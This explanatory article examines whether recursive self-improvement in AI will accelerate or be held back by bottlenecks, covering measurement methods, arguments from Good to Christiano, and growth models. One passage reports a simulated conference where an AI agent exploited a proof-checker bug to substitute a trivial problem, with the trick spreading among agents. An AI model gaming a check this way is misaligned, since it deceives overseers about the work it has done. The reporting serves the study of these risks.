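# Recursive self-improvement in AI: accelerating feedback loop or progress held back by bottlenecks

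## What is in dispute

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which then help make still more capable ones. In its simplest form, each AI system designs a better one (Conitzer, 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*). The mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965 and expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The idea stayed abstract for decades because no AI system could do useful research. By 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code and running many of the experiments at some leading AI companies. The argument had turned to whether each gain now brings the next one sooner or other limits hold progress near its old pace.

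The loop can run through a whole research system rather than a single program that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a system of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers in which the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. A modern AI company already looks much like this system.

### The steps of building a frontier model

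A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Work on one starts with ideas for changing the design of the neural network, the training method or the data. Engineers turn an idea into code, and the team tries it on small models, since a small run needs a tiny fraction of the computing power of a full one. The computing power used for these tests is called experiment compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent.

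Meanwhile, other staff prepare the data. The first and broadest phase of training uses huge collections of text and code, which software has to filter. Later phases need a way to tell good answers from bad. This may be a human-written label, a rating from a person or another model, or a practice task with a built-in verifier, meaning anything that scores an output without a person, such as a suite of software tests. The training run then adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers on many thousands of chips, while engineers watch for crashes. Afterward, staff evaluate the model with benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks), safety tests and trial use, and the results help them decide what to try next.

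Research engineers and research scientists do most of the work of AI research and development, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments running and build datasets. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. The report also ranks the tasks from easiest to hardest: engineering, conducting experiments, proposing them, and setting the strategy for a whole research programme. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for the last two. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

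AI has taken over the most work in engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code it was merging into its codebase. It also describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little explanation, and in about two hours Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging flag, a job that would normally have taken two to three days. At OpenAI, according to an employee's account in Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026), the company largely automates the training of experimental models, while people direct the experiments. Models also filter training data and grade answers on a very large scale. One participant at the Georgetown workshop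 had used his company's internal tools to generate around a thousand environments for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) observes in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic likewise says that AI still falls short of people in picking problems worth the effort, telling sound results from doubtful ones and knowing when to abandon a line of work. People at Anthropic also review code, and their review has become a bottleneck since Claude began producing so much of it. Developing a model also requires raising money, buying chips and running data centres, which lie outside the research itself.

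### Two expectations

Those who expect a strong feedback loop argue that most AI research consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which AI systems already do well. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart, according to Anthropic. If people keep only the small share of the work that involves setting directions, each of them steers far more research than before, even if models never acquire good research judgement. Models may well acquire it, since explaining why a joke is funny also once seemed out of reach.

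*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, predicts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands. Nearly all the newcomers would be AI systems that work around the clock and become more capable every month. On this view, a bottleneck delays progress rather than stopping it, because faster work on everything else brings forward the system that can clear it.

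People who expect bottlenecks to hold back progress also accept that AI systems will do more and more of the work. They mainly argue that speeding up part of a process speeds up the whole only so far, a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI did nine tenths of a project instantly, while the last tenth took people as long as before, the project would run ten times faster, and better AI for the nine tenths could not speed it up further.

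The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in a note of September 2026, expects some of this work to remain with people. He argues that people can hand AI whatever they understand well enough to specify as a task, while their own role moves to the work between the tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. His precedent is software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code but have kept their engineers and ship products only moderately faster. Toner and colleagues describe two other ways in which the feedback loop could fall short. Research may keep requiring new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make, so that people stay central even while progress is rapid. Or AI may take over an increasing share of the research and progress may level off anyway, because a given amount of computing power and effort no longer yields enough to drive the next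 improvement. A shortage of chips or data could have the same effect, however many AI systems a laboratory has doing research.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than about how to interpret them. Toner and colleagues give the example of models having trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress might take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could attribute it to poor software tools. Similarly, one side sees momentum in a growing list of automated tasks, but the list may only mean to the other side that AI has done the tasks that were easiest to describe and check. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the dispute in advance, so it is important to know exactly which claim each piece of data bears on.

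### Four claims under one name

The weakest claim is that AI helps AI research. Nobody in the debate denies this, but it implies little about how fast AI will progress, since programming languages and faster computers also helped AI research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost any technology contributes in some way to its own improvement.

A much stronger claim is that AI research is fully automated. That was not so in September 2026, when OpenAI wrote, in a statement that Narayanan quotes, that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today". Research can also be automatable without being automated. Cunningham and colleagues call it automatable once AI can, on its own, make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company with such a system could still employ people because regulation requires it or because organisations change slowly.

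Another claim is that progress has sped up, meaning that models improve faster now than they did some years ago. AI assistance can cause this, but so can more chips or staff. The speedup can also happen only once, as when a laboratory doubles its pace and then stays at the new pace.

The main dispute is over whether AI progress would keep speeding up by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that the growth rate rises as the technology advances, even while human labour and computing power stay constant. Whether it happens depends on how much each gain adds to research compared with how much harder the next gain is to find. An intelligence explosion is more extreme. Some authors use the term for any very large and fast rise in capability, while some economists use it for growth without bound in finite time.

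Fully automating AI research does not guarantee that progress will accelerate. If the difficulty of new discoveries grows faster than the research ability of AI systems, progress will slow even in a laboratory with no human staff. Progress can also accelerate while people still do some of the research, provided that each improvement in AI speeds up further research enough.

Authors use the term RSI for different points on this range. Anthropic uses it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. AISI calls the growing delegation of research work "AI R&D automation" and reserves RSI for a fully automated process that needs no human intervention. Cunningham and his co-authors, two of whom work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoid RSI as a technical term and ask only about self-sustaining acceleration. In a note for METR, two of them report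 that some people use RSI for any feedback at all, others only for feedback that produces faster-than-exponential growth, and others only for a process that runs without people.

Anthropic could achieve RSI by its own definition without any acceleration, and AI could cross the economists' threshold while Anthropic's staff were still choosing the experiments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines RSI broadly, as any process in which AI aids its own development and the resulting systems aid it further, and treats full autonomy as the case most likely to become explosive. The broad definition is more useful in a dispute about speed because it doesn't assume a particular degree of automation or rate of progress.

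### Measuring speed without a natural unit

To say that AI progress is speeding up, one needs a quantity to track over time. Capability has no standard unit, so researchers use three substitutes.

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, a scale on which "twice as much" has a definite meaning. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a method that halves that compute doubles the efficiency. By one simple measure in Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match the language model GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year.

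METR's time horizon for an AI system is the length of the tasks it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. Anthropic gives horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

*The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. A single benchmark is useful only for a while: early models all score near zero on it and later ones near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore fitted one equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

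score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α measures how sharply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that share tests with each of them.

The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. Adding a constant to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does multiplying every C and D by a positive constant and dividing every α by it. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one, and the published index uses a different scaling. As with degrees Celsius, differences between ECI scores can be compared but ratios cannot, so a score twice as high does not mean that a model is twice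 as capable.

On the original scale, the best models improved almost linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, though the fit used no dates. Ho and colleagues also found that capability on this scale tracks the logarithm of the time horizon. By their formula, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so the same progress is a steep exponential curve when measured by time horizon.

An estimate by Cunningham and colleagues implies a gain of about 4.5 ECI points for each doubling of training compute. They assume that better algorithms count for as much as extra chips. If so, a steady gain in points per year means that effective compute multiplies by the same factor each year. "Linear" progress on the ECI is therefore exponential growth in effective compute, and very fast by the standards of other industries. The dispute is over whether the yearly gain in ECI points increases.

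The table shows the three possible shapes with invented numbers. Each path begins with a doubling of effective compute that takes eight months.

| Path (invented numbers) | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total time to 16-fold | Shape on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes longer | 8 months | 12 | 18 | 27 | 65 months | Flattening curve |
| Each takes the same time | 8 months | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 months | Straight line |
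| Each takes less time | 8 months | 4 | 2 | 1 | 15 months | Steepening curve |

Models keep improving on all three paths. If the time per doubling kept halving on the path where it shrinks, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 16 months, which is an explosion in the economists' strict sense. In practice, some physical limit would stop this first.

The shape of the line is not enough to identify its cause. In past years the line was straight while inputs were growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, and that staff at frontier laboratories grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025. A steeper line could result from even faster growth in spending. If chips and staff were held constant, even a straight line would be remarkable, because the feedback loop would be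 supplying all of the growth.

Short records are also hard to interpret. Anthropic states that the time horizon now doubles about every four months, compared with seven months earlier, which would be a real acceleration. Its three examples alone show about four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second. Progress was faster than the older trend in both years, but it was slower in the second year than in the first. The ECI can also hide uneven progress because it reduces many skills to one number. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that involves images, so a company could improve the skills its own research needs with little sign of it on the index.

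According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic that recent progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That speed-up is equally consistent with a single jump to a new steady rate and with the early part of a continuing acceleration.

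## Arguments from first principles for a runaway loop and for a brake

For most of its history, the idea of an intelligence explosion had no measurements to support it, so supporters and critics argued from general facts about intelligence, research and evolution. Their arguments still matter because the short record of recent progress fits both a single jump and a lasting acceleration, and extrapolating from it requires an assumption about how the loop works.

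### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can put it to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the version that became famous. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

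1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is a better designer than the people who built it.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, so the process repeats.
5. Machine intelligence explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

As Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the repetition in step 4 is implicit in Good's passage, though Good did not state it.

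Even with that step added, the conclusion does not follow. The first four steps yield an endless series of better machines, but the total improvement can still be small. If the first machine improves on its predecessor by 10 per cent, the next by 5 per cent, the next by 2.5 per cent and so on, capability never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. The argument also leaves out how long each machine takes to design. If each machine is twice as capable as the last but takes twice as long to design, and the first takes a year, the eleventh takes more than a thousand years.

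A parody of Good's argument makes the gap easier to see. In *The Singularity*, a 2012 reply to commentators on his earlier paper, Chalmers credits the parody to a teacher in a Berkeley audience. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. One obvious flaw is that a teacher 10 per cent better than others need not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. Anyone who accepts Good's conclusion has to explain why designing AI is different.

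### Attempts to supply the premise

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise as a "proportionality thesis": within some class of systems, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If that is true, the gains do not shrink from one generation to the next. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument rules out such a series by definition, because each system must exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount. That makes the argument valid, but it leaves open whether machines could keep improving by that amount.

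Chalmers had no proof that it could, but he argued that small differences in design ability tend to produce much larger differences in what gets designed, and that smarter systems would find new methods instead of pushing one method to its limit. His fallback argument was that a system that does in one second what hundreds of brilliant people did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond us, even if its individual thoughts were no better than theirs. This argument requires only speed and numbers, so it is more relevant to today's AI companies, which can run many copies of one model.

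Proportional steps may still come slowly. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and shows that capability cannot become infinite by a finite date unless this time falls rapidly towards zero. If the generation time stayed fixed at, say, three months, growth could still be faster than exponential, but each trip around the loop would take another three months.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who did much to popularise the idea of RSI, treated it as an investment problem. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much new cognitive work a system gains when it uses its existing cognitive work to improve itself. He compared this return to k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a pile of uranium. A chain reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows exponentially when k is above 1. In the first self-sustaining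 pile, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because the reaction depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerge with a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had brought k to 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The delay has a counterpart in AI. A system can use better software almost at once, whereas better chips require a new factory. Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes:

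- *Fizzle (k below 1).* Returns grow only with the logarithm of effort. A million units of work then yield about 14 units of improvement, and adding those 14 to the original million raises the yield by only about a ten-thousandth of 1 per cent.
- *Combustion (k slightly above 1).* AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries and grows roughly exponentially. Growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work.
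- *Explosion (k well above 1 for prompt returns alone).* A system improves its own software, or obtains more computers, so quickly that it doesn't have to wait for new factories.

Yudkowsky's case for an explosion rests partly on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so the difficulty of building better brains did not seem to rise steeply. He admitted that this was a great simplification. The comparison is also weak evidence about engineering, because natural selection and research laboratories produce improvements in very different ways.

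Feedback still matters when k is below 1. At k = 0.9, one unit of improvement from outside eventually produces ten units in total, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "reproduction number" for AI progress and likewise finds that feedback too weak to sustain itself can still speed progress up considerably. In its strongest scenario, feedback cuts the time between human-level AI and superintelligence from 72 years to less than six months, before rising difficulty ends the acceleration. Those durations depend on illustrative thresholds and parameters, so they are not forecasts.

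In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the problem as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort applied to improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress continues at the same rate if both double, but slows by a third if effort doubles while recalcitrance triples. Bostrom expected effort to rise sharply once the AI system supplied most of it. He also argued that recalcitrance might be low for a time, because a system might be one insight away from a large gain, able to expand onto existing computers, or able to read a vast library it had not yet absorbed. AI developers have already used part of that last source of gains by training models on much of the text available online.

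The ratio helps organise the question, but it can't be used to predict anything until someone estimates recalcitrance independently of the progress it is supposed to explain. Thorstad (2022) argues more broadly in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for doubt. Defenders can reply with the weaker claim that a loop that ran for only a few years before levelling off could still raise capability by many orders of magnitude. Thorstad's challenge still applies to this claim, because even a few years of rapid growth would need an argument.

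### The complexity brake

In a 2011 article, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" slows progress. The more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder the next advance becomes, because each answer exposes more detail and calls for more specialised theories. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their reasoning. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that software requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. They thought scientists were unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045 unless science accelerated massively.

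AI developers largely got around the part about the brain by training large neural networks on data, which produced abilities that nobody had explained beforehand. In his 1965 abstract, Good had already predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. But the brake may also apply to AI development itself, since every improvement to a training process leaves the next researcher a more complicated process to improve.

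A more general reply is that rising difficulty matters only relative to research capacity, which is also rising. *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, cites an estimate that keeping chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, whereas a company with an AI system capable of research could start running about 20 times as many copies of it within hours by taking chips from other work. However, this comparison covers only the thinking. The copies would still have to wait for experiments, and chips running extra copies can't also run experiments.

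### Intelligence outside a single mind

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejected the view of intelligence behind Good's argument. He argued that intelligence is situated, meaning that a mind solves problems with a particular body, in a particular environment, using inherited tools and knowledge. A human brain in an octopus's body, he suggested, might not survive for long. He also argued that people with extraordinary IQs seldom make extraordinary discoveries, and that much of what any educated adult can do comes from language, books and institutions. On this view, improving the brain alone soon brings little benefit because the surroundings become the limit, and civilisation as a whole, not a single mind, would create an AI better than ourselves.

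This is a strong objection to an isolated machine that rewrites its own code. It has less force against an AI company, which gives its models tools, colleagues, computers and much of civilisation's written knowledge. Some systems also improve without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. But a board game has a complete environment and a clear winner, which most research lacks.

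Chollet also argued that science already improves itself, since discoveries provide better instruments and methods for making discoveries. Yet, in his judgement, exponentially growing effort has produced only linear progress. Yudkowsky had replied to this kind of argument four years earlier. He argued that farming, science and computers did not let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or change how those neurons work. An AI system could use its gains to improve the system doing the research, so the human record may be a poor guide.

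Linear output from exponential effort does not by itself imply a brake, either. Suppose that each equal step in capability takes twice as much research as the last. If each step also doubles the amount of research that AI systems can do on the same chips, the steps come at a steady pace. If each step raises research capacity by 50%, every step takes a third longer than the one before. If it triples capacity, every step takes a third less time. Chollet's observation covers only how much research a step takes, while growth models also include how much the step adds to research capacity.

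In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, an event they called "foom". Hanson argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements by many contributors, who copy and buy from one another. In his view, a single project has little chance of outpacing everyone else, however clever its central idea, because it would have to produce more useful innovations than the rest of the world combined.

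Hanson argued against a sudden local lead but accepted that growth could be fast. Yudkowsky cites Hanson's prediction from the 1990s that an economy run on machine intelligence would double at intervals of between a month and a year. The reply to Hanson's argument about a local lead is that AI research is far more concentrated than the economy as a whole. A company with the best model can keep it for internal use, put thousands of copies to work on its successor and keep the results secret. How much this helps the company depends on whether rivals can catch up by copying published methods, hiring staff or studying released models.

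### A gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 for what he called slow takeoff. In his view, before anyone builds an AI system that is extremely good at research, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse, and people will be using it. Its effects will build up gradually because many teams are competing to turn each partial success into something useful. He made the idea testable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than any economic growth the world has seen. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double.

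Supporters of a sudden takeoff point out that people have achieved far more than chimpanzees despite having similar brains. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build a civilisation, so a modest change in the brain could improve those abilities enormously. But AI developers measure and pursue useful abilities all the time, so fewer large gains remain that one small change could produce.

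Smooth progress can still lead to an abrupt change in behaviour. In the Chicago pile, the physicists withdrew a control rod a few inches at a time. The neutron level rose and then levelled off after each early withdrawal, but after the last one it kept climbing. Someone who had seen only the earlier readings would have expected it to level off again. Steady progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index therefore gives some support to Christiano's view of how AI systems have improved so far, but it does not rule out a threshold ahead.

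### The exchange in 2026

AI systems that can do research have made these arguments more concrete, although Conitzer wrote in November 2026 that there were still no clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of RSI. Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, updated the complexity-brake argument in his March 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that models will automate engineering and much routine research. But he argues that a runaway loop requires models to keep producing better models, each round to bring a bigger gain than the last, and friction not to build up along the way. He expects friction to prevent a runaway loop.

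Lambert's first reason is that automated research works best when it has a single score to improve, while leading researchers have to combine many ideas without making the model worse in other ways. He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later phases of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. His second reason is that extra agents bring diminishing returns. A researcher gains a great deal from directing three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. AI managers could come up with the tasks instead, but Lambert expects diminishing returns there too, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. His third reason is that people will continue to decide which projects receive billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

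The problem of similar copies is the hardest to overcome by adding more AI. The argument about human managers is weaker because it assumes that models will not learn to choose good tasks, which is part of the dispute. Lambert also expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, but he does not specify the scale.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the AI critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) questions the word "self". He observes that something has to generate the signal that tells a system whether it has improved, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful. Recent gains in coding and mathematics came largely from reinforcement learning on answers that software can check. These gains do not show that models are getting better at choosing problems or abandoning a failed approach. If many copies of one model train and judge one another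 without varied input, he expects their choices to converge, much as a microphone near its own loudspeaker howls.

However, a company can feed the loop new data, experimental results, different models and occasional human corrections while AI does nearly everything else. Salvaggio's objection is more serious for full autonomy than for the broader kind of RSI in which people still steer. It would be much weaker if training on tasks that a program can score also improved judgement on tasks that no program can score.

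*From AGI to ASI* describes three forms of AI self-improvement. AI systems can improve their own code and hardware designs; they can produce data, tools and proofs that later systems learn from; and groups of them can divide up work and put the resources they save into further specialisation. The report compares these forms with genetic, cultural and cooperative evolution in humans. A brake on one form need not stop the others, although the report notes that specialisation among today's AI agents is often superficial and that most of the benefit of using them in groups comes from working in parallel.

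The same report treats evaluation as one of the most plausible practical barriers. A loop that optimises hard against a flawed test will learn to exploit the flaw. In one simulated mathematics conference, an AI agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly among the other agents. AI may also help to police such failures, since several agents protested and tried to alert the organisers, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

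Another possible barrier is that models may be limited to concepts people have already formed. The report expresses doubt that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. AI systems have since proved long-open mathematical conjectures, including the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, so they can clearly go beyond what people already knew. But proving an existing conjecture is a different task from inventing the concepts needed to state it. Even if every system had this limit, faster and larger groups of AI systems might still outperform human organisations.

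### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of the dispute is about words. No experiment can settle whether a company full of AI agents and a few human managers counts as a "self", or which scale makes progress truly linear. Most of the other disagreements are empirical, and each requires a different measurement.

| Point in dispute | Measurement that bears on it | Result that would favour a runaway loop |
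|---|---|---|
| Do gains outpace rising difficulty? | Research effort needed for each equal gain in capability, counting the work of AI systems | Each gain adds more to research capacity than the next one costs |
| Do the rounds get shorter? | Time between models that differ by a fixed gain in capability, with chips and staff held constant | The interval keeps shrinking over several generations |
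| Do extra AI researchers keep helping? | Output of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents with the same experiment compute | Output rises nearly in proportion to their number |
| Does skill at checkable tasks carry over? | Expert ratings and later replication of research that has no automatic score | Quality rises along with scores in coding and mathematics |
| Can AI systems supply their own feedback? | Progress over many rounds without new human labels, judged by tests the systems never see | Gains continue on the hidden tests |
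| Can one company pull away? | The gap between the leading company and its rivals as AI does more of the research | The gap widens even when rivals have similar computing power |

Measuring rising difficulty comes closest to testing Good's missing premise, but this is hard because companies change their chips, staff, data and methods all at once. An experiment that held the other inputs constant would isolate the contribution of AI research labour, although the company running it would have to give up some growth.

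## Growth models and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration

In 1995, long before AI systems could do research, the economist Charles Jones published an equation for growth when ideas get harder to find. Most recent models of RSI start from it. The equation reduces the gap in Good's argument to a comparison between how much extra research labour helps and how quickly the next improvement gets harder.

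### The Jones equation

Applied to AI, the equation is:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is its rate of improvement, and L is research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. At λ = 0.6, it multiplies progress by only about 1.5, because some researchers duplicate each other's work and all of them spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The full equation also has a constant multiplier, which only sets the units.

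Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = L^λ ÷ A^β

Suppose β = 0.5 and the research team never grows. Each doubling of A then cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent, so efficiency keeps improving, but more and more slowly. To hold the growth rate steady, a company has to add researchers fast enough for L^λ to grow as fast as A^β. When it does, A grows λ/β times as fast as research labour.

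This ratio is the return to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. At r = 1.2, doubling all the research ever done multiplies efficiency by about 2.3. Economists can estimate r from years in which people did nearly all the work, but applying the estimate to AI researchers assumes that the next idea will be as hard for them to find as it would be for people.

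### Letting AI supply the labour

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its computing power, C, and on how efficiently each copy uses it. As Ord shows, one can then write L = C × A and substitute this into the Jones equation:

dA/dt = (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With computing power fixed, A's growth rate depends only on A. Each doubling of A doubles research labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while rising difficulty divides it by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is greater than β, that is, if r > 1. It stays constant if the two are equal, which makes growth exponential, and falls if β is greater.

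The table works this out for λ = 0.6. It measures time in units of the first doubling.

| β | r = λ/β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for all later doublings together with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 7.5 | About 15 |
| 0.6 | 1 | The same | 10 | No limit |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 7% longer | 13.9 | No limit |

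If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold gain takes 3.7 years when β is 0.5, five years when it is 0.6 and seven years when it is 0.7. Efficiency becomes infinite after about seven and a half years when β is 0.5, but never does in the other two cases. The three paths look similar for the first few doublings. A company just above the threshold would see no sudden jump, and one just below it could still make very fast progress.

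Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives another example, measuring progress in research papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If those later doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the doublings slow down only if each one takes more than twice as many papers as the last.

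r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, and λ affects how sharply. Forethought calculates that at r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but this sets λ to 1, which ignores duplicated effort. At λ = 0.6, the same r makes each doubling only about 20 per cent longer. Even on Forethought's slowing path, growth is fast at first. If the first doubling takes a month, efficiency rises about 30-fold in a little under a year.

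The letter r has other meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, which is 1.1 in the example where λ/β is 1.2. Both definitions put the threshold at 1, but their values are not interchangeable. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, r stands for baseline research productivity and has no threshold.

### When acceleration reaches infinity

If A improves at rate f(A), the time each small step takes is its size divided by f(A). Ord's blow-up condition is that these times, summed over all levels up to infinity, have a finite total, so that A becomes infinite by a finite date. When f(A) is a power of A, the total is finite whenever the exponent is above 1, even at 1.1. Any lasting acceleration in the Jones equation with AI labour therefore makes A infinite by a finite date.

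Whether accelerating growth makes A infinite in finite time depends on the form of the equation. If A improved at the rate A × log A, its growth rate would rise forever, but A would be finite on every date. Ord suggests that such growth could occur if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers rose, because they would learn a little from one another. He considers this a narrow possibility in a continuous model.

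It is much wider if improvement comes in separate rounds, because A then stays finite unless the rounds get shorter quickly enough. In Ord's comparison, A never becomes infinite by a finite date if the nth round takes 1/n of a year, even when every round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, A does become infinite by a finite date, even when the rounds add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

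Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Exponential growth often describes the early part of an S-shaped curve well, and the same could be true of faster-than-exponential growth. The useful prediction is that progress will speed up over some range before a limit left out of the model takes effect. Knowing that r is above 1 is not enough to work out how wide that range is.

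### When people keep some of the tasks

The models so far assume that AI does all the research. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model the stage before that by dividing the production of ideas into many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. The tasks are "weak links", meaning that a very large amount of one cannot make up for too little of another.

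The strictest version requires all the tasks in fixed proportions, which gives the same ceiling as Amdahl's law. If AI does 90 per cent of the work instantly, research speeds up at most tenfold, because the researchers can all move to the remaining tasks, and each of these then gets ten times as much human labour as before.

The ceiling is higher if tasks can partly replace one another, as when a company can make up for poor experimental design by running more experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and between 0 and 1 the scarcer task still limits output. If AI can do a share α of the tasks without limit, the tasks left to people limit research output to (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what people could produce alone.

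| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest speed-up with fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Highest speed-up with some substitution (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
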